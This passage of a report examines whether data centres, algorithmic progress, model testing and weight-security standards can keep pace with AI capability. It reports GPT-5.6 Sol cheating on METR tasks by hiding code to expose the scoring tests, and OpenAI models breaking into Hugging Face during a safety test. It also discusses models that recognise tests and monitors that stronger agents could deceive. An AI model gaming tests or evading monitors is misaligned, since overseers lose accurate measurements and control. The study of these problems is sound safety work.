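At least one large data centre is now expected sooner than before. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after its start. Epoch AI now projects that Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, although the two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

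Growth in AI chip sales shows some signs of slowing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further decline, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which as of July had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales. The drop from the 2023 rate is weak evidence for the lead-time argument, because the rush that followed ChatGPT took place that year.

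Funding may limit growth before construction does. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or outside investors. However, Epoch AI concluded in its August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

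The exception for training runs is harder to check. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year, but that figure is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent slowdown.

The lead times in Epoch's table look about right, and the measured 2.1 years for a gigawatt site falls within its range. The predicted effect on growth had not appeared in the leading companies' spending by late 2026. The forecast could still prove correct, because its longest delays come from building new chip factories, which are needed only once investment is several times larger than today's.

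### When chips stop being comparable

All these growth rates measure computing power as a single quantity. That worked well while most AI chips were GPUs or similar chips, but designs are now diverging. An operation on 4-bit numbers isn't equivalent to one on 16-bit numbers, and some newer chips keep their memory on the processor itself, so forecasters can't judge them by the speed of separate memory chips. Epoch AI's data on memory bandwidth exclude Groq and Cerebras, which both build such chips.

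Even among the chips that Epoch AI covers, performance per dollar varies widely. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The average over all chips had taken almost three years to rise by the same factor, so a change in which chips companies buy could have as much effect as years of better designs. Part of the gap between the two chips arises because Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

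A forecaster could track each type of chip separately and identify whether memory, connections, manufacturing or software currently limits it. This would probably make little difference to forecasts for the next two years or so, since most spending still goes to Nvidia's GPUs and companies have already designed many of the sites that will house them. Over five years or more, a new design that removed one of these limits could break the trend, and a forecast based on the 49 percent average would miss it.

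## Does slow hardware hold back capability as well as safety?

A shortage of chips or electricity slows the development of AI models as well as the systems meant to contain them. Better software can still raise capability on a fixed stock of chips, perhaps at about half the recent rate. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research could raise that rate.

### What a chip shortage would do to capability

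Developers need new data centres to train better models, yet the argument for an engineering bottleneck assumes that models keep improving while safeguards wait for construction. According to Epoch AI, slower growth in compute also means fewer or smaller experiments, which makes better algorithms harder to discover. If capability depended on hardware alone, a shortage would lengthen capability's doubling time and reduce how far safeguards lag behind, without government action.

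Software weakens this link. Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth from three factors:

1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) ≈ 11

If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, only the factor of 3 would remain, which is 45 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

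An estimate based on METR's time horizons gives nearly the same share. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this figure with a range of 31 to 71 percent. If software progress continued unchanged while compute stayed fixed, a doubling time of four months would become

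4 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 8.7 months

If hardware growth stopped completely, the time horizon would grow about 18-fold over a three-year project instead of 512-fold. Safety engineers would have a much easier job, but they would still have to plan for considerably stronger models. The 18-fold figure may be too high, because software progress may itself depend on having more compute.

### How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve?

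Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and estimating how much less compute later models need to reach it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the estimates below. Genewein and colleagues cite the sixfold figure.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at small scale | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
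| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pre-training, without separating scales | 3-fold | 8 months |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Performance across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 5 months |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 4 months |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Reinforcement learning and other post-training methods can improve a model without making pre-training more efficient. Researchers also disagree about whether better training data counts as a better algorithm. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, thinks most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

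Algorithmic efficiency is also hard to measure. Researchers usually calculate it as whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain. Estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, so the efficiency figures are too. If a developer used twice as much compute as outsiders think, outsiders will credit its algorithms with a gain that came from the extra compute.

Estimates of efficiency progress also depend on the performance level chosen. Matching an ability that another developer has already demonstrated can be much easier than producing it first, particularly if a developer can train on the stronger model's outputs. An estimate based on catching up may therefore be far higher than the rate at which efficiency improves at the frontier.

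Similar estimates may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of 6 to 8 months. One, from Epoch AI, measures the compute needed for training, while another is based on the prices people pay to run open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Their agreement therefore supports a threefold rate less strongly than it first appears to.

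For a hardware shortage, the most important finding is that pre-training efficiency has improved faster at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with a simple formula, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If real progress works like this, a freeze in hardware would eventually stop capability from growing as well.

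Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation in which compute limits progress less. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. In a shortage, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they already have. Past data cannot show how well that search would go, so the 8.7-month doubling time is quite uncertain.

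### Falling prices for tokens and for tasks

Prices show how quickly efficiency gains reach users. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold each year. Part of this drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition. When they compare only open models and adjust for falling hardware prices, they attribute about a threefold drop per year to better algorithms.

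Most of these services charge by the token, but what a user wants is a finished task:

cost per task = price per token × number of tokens used

These two prices can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that solved about 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. Conversely, a model that reasons for longer can make tasks more expensive even as tokens get cheaper.

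*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index that adjusts for quality, as statistical agencies do for computers. The index combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score estimated from public benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the capability score give falls of 29 to 59 percent a year. The average posted price rose slightly, so the decline came entirely from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

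Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had risen or fallen. One estimate is compatible with anything from prices nearly halving each year to more than quadrupling. The uncertainty is mainly because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

Zhu's 40 percent fall is much smaller than the 5- to 10-fold fall found by Gundlach and colleagues, which equals 80 to 90 percent. Gundlach and colleagues track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The periods also differ. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, whereas Zhu's figure covers only the months from January 2025 onwards. These differences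 may not explain the whole gap, since the prices of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year.

The steepest of these estimates is for the cost of completing tasks. Emberson and Roodman found that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they cannot confirm or refute it.

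These prices don't show how much compute the next advance will require. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from METR, explains that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only for models that can reach it. An ability that no model has yet cannot become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues also find that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Slow hardware may therefore delay new abilities while doing little to stop existing ones from spreading.

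### Does compute limit AI-driven research?

AI systems could weaken the hardware limit by searching for better algorithms. A company could run many more copies of a model than the number of researchers it could hire, but it would still need compute to test the copies' ideas. How much this weakens the limit depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

Economists often describe such a trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

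Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI systems, and a is the weight on compute. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − r). Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

Suppose a = 0.5, r = −1 and K = 1. The formula becomes

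Y = 2L / (L + 1)

Output is 1 with one unit of labour and stays below 2 however much labour the company adds. If r is 0.5 instead, output has no upper limit.

| Research labour (L) | Output if r = −1 (σ = 0.5) | Output if r = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Even if labour and compute are complements, limited compute will not necessarily stop progress soon. With r = −0.1 (σ ≈ 0.91), for example, unlimited labour could still raise output 1,024-fold. A ceiling that high would hardly reassure anyone building safeguards, so the exact value of σ matters.

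In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so if the two are easy substitutes, the companies should have shifted strongly towards compute.

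The first model counts all research compute equally and gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models, so each useful experiment needs more compute as models grow. It gives σ = −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

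Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. The results would still hold if the true ratio were different but constant, but they could be invalid if it varied, especially in the second model. Their work shows that the need for near-frontier experiments matters a lot, but not how strong that need is.

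Tadepalli examines a different limit, which is that automated researchers need chips to run. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a chip can perform on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without enlarging the automated workforce.

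Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the acceleration. Capability improves comfortably faster than needed. Acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

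Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. In their calibration, a 10 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.6 points. Each point would have to make research 15 percent more productive for that increase to produce another 10 percent gain in efficiency. They estimate that each point makes research only about 9 percent more productive, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

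The 9 percent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising. Progress can speed up for a while even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself, so METR's finding that Anthropic has accelerated doesn't contradict their result.

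The 15 percent threshold is no more certain than the return, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. With the other inputs unchanged, a sixfold gain would lower the threshold to about 9 percent and a tenfold gain to 7 percent. Published efficiency estimates vary enough that the same calculation can give either answer. Tadepalli likewise finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Chip supply will probably slow AI-driven research somewhat, but these estimates are too weak for safety planners to rely on that slowdown.

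### Cheaper AI for defenders and attackers

Hardware and software improvements together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, a developer that pays $100,000 a month for a model to check everything its agents do would pay about $6,000 a month for the same checks two years later.

The savings shrink if the agents do more work or become harder to supervise. Checking four times as many actions would use up a year's savings. A stronger agent may also deceive the old monitor, and lower prices don't help until someone has a monitor that can catch it.

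Attackers benefit from the same price cuts. An attack that needs $1 million of computation today would cost about $16,000 after three years. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system from OpenAI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Each flaw could give someone with limited access to a computer much greater control over it. Cheap searches of this kind help defenders repair software, but also help attackers find unrepaired flaws.

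Lower inference costs do little to help finish a secure building, which still has to be designed and built, while attackers may need only an existing model and enough money to run it.

### How long do safeguards on closed models help?

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Once people can download a model comparable to a closed one, they can run it without the closed developer's filters and misuse monitoring, and nobody can take it back.

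A safeguard against deliberate misuse that exists only on closed models may therefore delay access to a dangerous ability by only about four months. If the safeguard arrives a year after the ability appears, open models will already have offered the same ability for about eight months, and people who want to misuse it could switch to those models.

Four months is still enough time for software companies to repair known flaws and for a six-week safety project to finish well before open models catch up. But a three-year project that starts when the ability first appears in a closed model would finish 32 months too late.

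The estimate is for general capability, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Hardware also limits who can use the largest open models, though this limit gradually weakens as costs fall. Kimi K2.6, for example, needs about 500 gigabytes of fast memory for its weights alone.

The four-month limit applies to controls on what customers do. Closed developers also need to stop unreleased models from escaping test environments and protect model weights from theft. Those safeguards remain useful after open models catch up with earlier closed models, because by then the closed developers will be training stronger ones.

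## Can testing keep up with the models?

Running an existing test on a new model takes a week or two. Writing harder tests takes much longer, and for about six months in 2026 METR's task suite could not reliably measure the strongest models. Experiments with human participants are even slower, so their results may describe models that developers have already replaced.

### What a test requires

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safety tests measure how it tends to behave, for example whether it cheats when it has the chance. Both need tasks, secure machines, compute and a way to grade the results. METR's tests also need human baselines, which are timed attempts at the same tasks by skilled people.

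METR says that testing a new model typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access. For an unreleased model they have to add access controls, and for an open one they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because METR's tasks are private. Next, they use a small set of practice tasks to adjust the software that gives the model its tools. They then launch about 1,000 runs, which should take a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task turns out to need repair, and staff have to restart the runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review them.

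Setting up access and fixing infrastructure take about as long for a weak model as for a strong one. Most other needs grow with the model's ability:

| Requirement | Why it grows |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Models solve the old ones, so testers have to write longer and harder ones |
| Human baselines | People need more time for longer tasks |
| Secure machines | A stronger model is more likely to find a way out |
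| Compute | Longer attempts use more tokens |
| Graders | Software can check whether a program works, but experts have to judge open-ended work |
| Calendar time | Long human attempts and expert reviews take longer |

A safety test in July 2026 showed the need for secure machines. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during the test.

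### How METR's suite ran out

METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, and the newest models could already complete about half of them. Ten months later, METR released a larger version with 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because some tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the results more precise. The upper end of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

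The improvement did not last long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. In May, METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, five of the 228 tasks take people at least that long. With so few, one faulty task or one choice in the analysis can noticeably change a model's score. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less.

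How long a suite stays useful depends on the longest horizon it can measure, its ceiling:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(ceiling ÷ current horizon)

In January, the longest horizon in METR's table was 5.3 hours and the ceiling was about 16 hours, which left room for 1.6 doublings. The suite should have lasted about six months at a four-month doubling time, or nearly five at 89 days. METR posted its warning after just over three months. A ceiling of 32 hours would have added only one doubling, but people need twice as long for each of the longest tasks, so the work required for long tasks grows much faster than the time they gain.

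In November, more than six months after the warning, Kinniment and colleagues published the update that added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated how long people would need for these tasks rather than timing human attempts. This saved time, but it makes the new horizons harder to verify.

Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. Axios reports that many frontier models now score highly on routine tests, making it hard to tell how capable they are. The networking company Cisco built its own benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, says that if every model scores 95 percent, developers may have trained on the test.

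A harder test can be expensive even before anyone runs it. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. One developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the test could become a search for weaknesses in other people's systems.

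### One model, three scores

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

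| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats cheating as equivalent to solving the task. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The highest score under these rules is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time.

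METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but one purpose of testing is to catch models that depart from the trend, and evaluators can't catch them by assuming that the trend continues.

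Testers can at least look for cheating. Bengio and colleagues report that models also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. Testers can read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but that reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers could tell the difference only with deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

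### The price of human baselines

The cost of timing people is easy to calculate:

cost = tasks × people per task × hours per attempt × hourly pay

The table assumes 50 tasks, three people for each task, pay of $100 an hour and a 40-hour working week.

| Length of each task | Total cost | Shortest time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $60,000 | half a day |
| 40 hours | $600,000 | 1 week |
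| 160 hours | $2.4 million | 4 weeks |
| 640 hours | $9.6 million | 16 weeks |

Failed attempts raise the cost because METR uses only successful ones to calculate how long a task takes. For the longer tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. At that rate, three successes require almost six attempts. If failures take as long as successes, 50 tasks of 40 hours would cost about $1.2 million instead of $600,000. Cost has also influenced which tasks METR writes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that few of its tasks heavily penalize a single mistake, partly because this makes human baselines cheaper. A single mistake often matters more in real work.

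These sums are large for a non-profit such as METR, which wrote in late 2025 that each of its main programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). The same sums are small for a developer such as Anthropic, which spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute.

Hiring more people speeds up testing only to a point. Ten people would need 15 weeks to make 150 attempts at 40-hour tasks, while 150 people would need one week. More money could not shorten that week, because if several people split a task, their times would not show how long one person needs. If horizons keep doubling every four months, then about 21 months after they pass 16 hours, a task at the horizon will take a person four months. Horizons would then double in the time one person took to complete a single baseline.

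Testers can avoid that delay by starting early, since people can attempt a four-month task long before any model can. They can also estimate how long a task takes people, as METR did for most of the long tasks in its January suite. ErnestScribbler found that errors in such estimates matter less for the growth rate than for a single model's horizon. Measured times are not very precise either. When METR compared people fixing issues in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

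Testers can also estimate difficulty partly from the models' own results, as Fithian did. This works best for tasks that some models solve and others don't. A task that no model solves is clearly hard, but the results don't show how hard. Some tests need no baseline. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a particular test network without knowing how long a person would take.

Comparing how fast people work with and without AI is becoming difficult, even for evaluators who can afford to do it. METR had been running an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but it now considers the method unreliable. It reports that some developers refuse to take part, or leave out the tasks they expect AI to speed up most. Others run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on one task is no longer a good measure of how fast they work.

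### A biology trial overtaken by new models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that somebody could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that represented stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The staff who assessed the results did not know each participant's group.

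The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), which is not a significant difference. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), but this could be chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

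The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is better evidence against a very large benefit than against a smaller one.

The trial also tested models that were no longer the best available when its results came out. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and participants could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once those were released partway through. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial started, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimates that its time horizon on software tasks is about six times that of o3. Software horizons do not measure how much a model helps in a laboratory,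 so they cannot be used to scale up the trial's result. Hong and colleagues warn against reading that result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

The laboratory work took only eight weeks of those eight months, so faster analysis and publication could have removed much of the delay. But a more precise trial would need more people or more time, and this one was already large. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, roughly nine times the total for all the human baselines in METR's 2025 paper.

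Developers can act before such results arrive. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When evidence is late, this approach causes users some inconvenience but does not leave a dangerous model unprotected, as long as the safeguards work.

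### What evaluators say they lack

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Some larger tests also need so much compute that they are becoming unaffordable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

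Staff are also scarce, and METR says it has limited capacity and may skip some models entirely. Its tracker, last updated in May, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a published horizon. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing limits in today's testing systems and in how the United States governs new risks.

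Part of this shortage depends more on developers' willingness, the subject of premise 4, than on engineering. A developer could give testers three weeks instead of three days, or raise their usage limits, without new technology, but it would have to accept a later release and give up some compute. Public funding could pay for more staff and compute, but it would not by itself make developers open their models to outsiders.

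Testing with deeper access also takes longer. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic took about as long as the gap between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, testers will have less time to check each new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing company Apollo Research, wants outside testers to examine models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. Earlier access would also give testers more time, although a model can still change after the test, before training ends. To deal with models that recognise tests, METR is considering highly realistic simulations, but does not know whether they are feasible.

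Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety should depend less on the final test. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Testing an engine against bird strikes is only one step in showing that it is safe. They want AI developers to build a similar argument for safety, called a safety case, from the start of development until they retire the model. A delayed test would then leave a gap in the evidence instead of removing most of it. The comparison has limits, because engineers can explain an engine's safety in far more detail than AI developers can explain a model's behavior.

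### How much can AI speed up testing?

AI agents work fast and are getting cheaper, so testers can repeat a test more often. Models also help METR find cheating in its runs. METR has started using AI to analyse records of coding agents' work and estimate how much time the agents save, as an alternative to its experiment with software developers.

Faster agents alone would not shorten METR's tests much. If a test takes ten working days and the runs account for one of them, even instant runs would save only 10 percent. Automating repairs and reviews could save more. Repairing infrastructure is ordinary software work, which suits AI agents well. Reviewing is harder to automate, because the reviewer has to notice anything the tested model tried to hide. In an experiment by METR, the accuracy of an AI monitor depended on how capable it was relative to the agent it watched. Testers of a new frontier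 model may have no stronger model to use as a monitor.

Models have so far been least helpful at designing new tests, as METR's November update showed. According to Newsroom America, they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that experts will still have to grade some open-ended work.

Automation could also make tests less informative. Naam argues that tests with automatic scoring already favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people do at work. If testers automate whatever is easiest to score, they will get many more results on the tasks that models already do best.

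## How long does it take to secure and contain frontier models?

In 2026, developers repaired weaknesses in their test environments within days or weeks, but some repairs did not last. Protecting model weights from the most capable states takes years, and the group drafting a standard for this protection hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Several of the year's failures involved mistakes that existing methods could have prevented, which makes them weaker evidence that engineering is slow.

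### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting weights from theft. Each level corresponds to a class of attackers it should stop. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
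|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, an ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Strict limits on access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
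| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, very few permitted suppliers, eight layers |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into one target. SL4 should stop operations that leading institutions can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 assumes a priority that only a handful of operations receive. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare an operation of this priority to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

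RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. Strong software security doesn't help much if an employee can walk out with a copy, so each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore says only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most such attacks.

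### Why the highest level needs new buildings and chips

A company can reach the lower security levels largely by buying existing products and enforcing strict rules. From SL4 up, RAND does not trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because states may know of flaws years before anyone else.

A hardware limit on outgoing data is one alternative. Even if every other defence fails, the thief still has to get a very large file out:

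time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries at most 10 kilobytes a second. Copying them would take 100 million seconds, or more than three years. The same connection could carry about 2,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly five bytes each.

The limit also hinders legitimate work. Some of RAND's experts considered it very useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues would require developers to carry larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted storage devices. They warn that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which some developers do to get around the power limits of a single site.

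Other protections belong in the building itself. Computers emit faint signals that can reveal what they are processing, so a secure site needs shielding and filtered power. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They also require entrances that admit one person at a time and protected cable routes.

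AI chips need to keep model weights secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial security designs generally don't cover physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to develop these protections, and AI developers have to request them before the chip's architecture is decided.

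SL5 also requires trustworthy suppliers and staff. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to inspect components for tampering and vet employees much more thoroughly, but they do not know whether companies can vet people well enough without government help. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the group behind the standard, said in the talk *Security* that US security clearances are too slow for an industry that employs many foreign engineers.

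Some of this work is research rather than engineering. RAND deliberately left out measures that would need novel research, but Thiergart and colleagues add a requirement to detect malicious material in training data. They describe robust detection as an open research problem and do not know whether the necessary breakthroughs will happen. A finished building and better chips therefore wouldn't be enough to meet their standard.

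Securing the weights leaves a developer's ideas exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to the techniques that make models better. Someone can pass on such a technique in a brief conversation, so a slow connection offers little protection. Stolen weights are ready to use, but a thief who took a technique would still need the compute to train a model with it.

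### How far away is SL5?

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Sella Nevo, who led that study, later wrote that if national security suddenly depended on SL5, the United States would still be years from having it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year government programme that would start with small prototypes, and expects full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars.

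The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, has set the most specific target. The group was founded in March 2025, and security staff from several AI companies take part in it. It wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. On that schedule, an SL5 system would be running between mid-2028 and mid-2030, roughly three to five years after the group started work.

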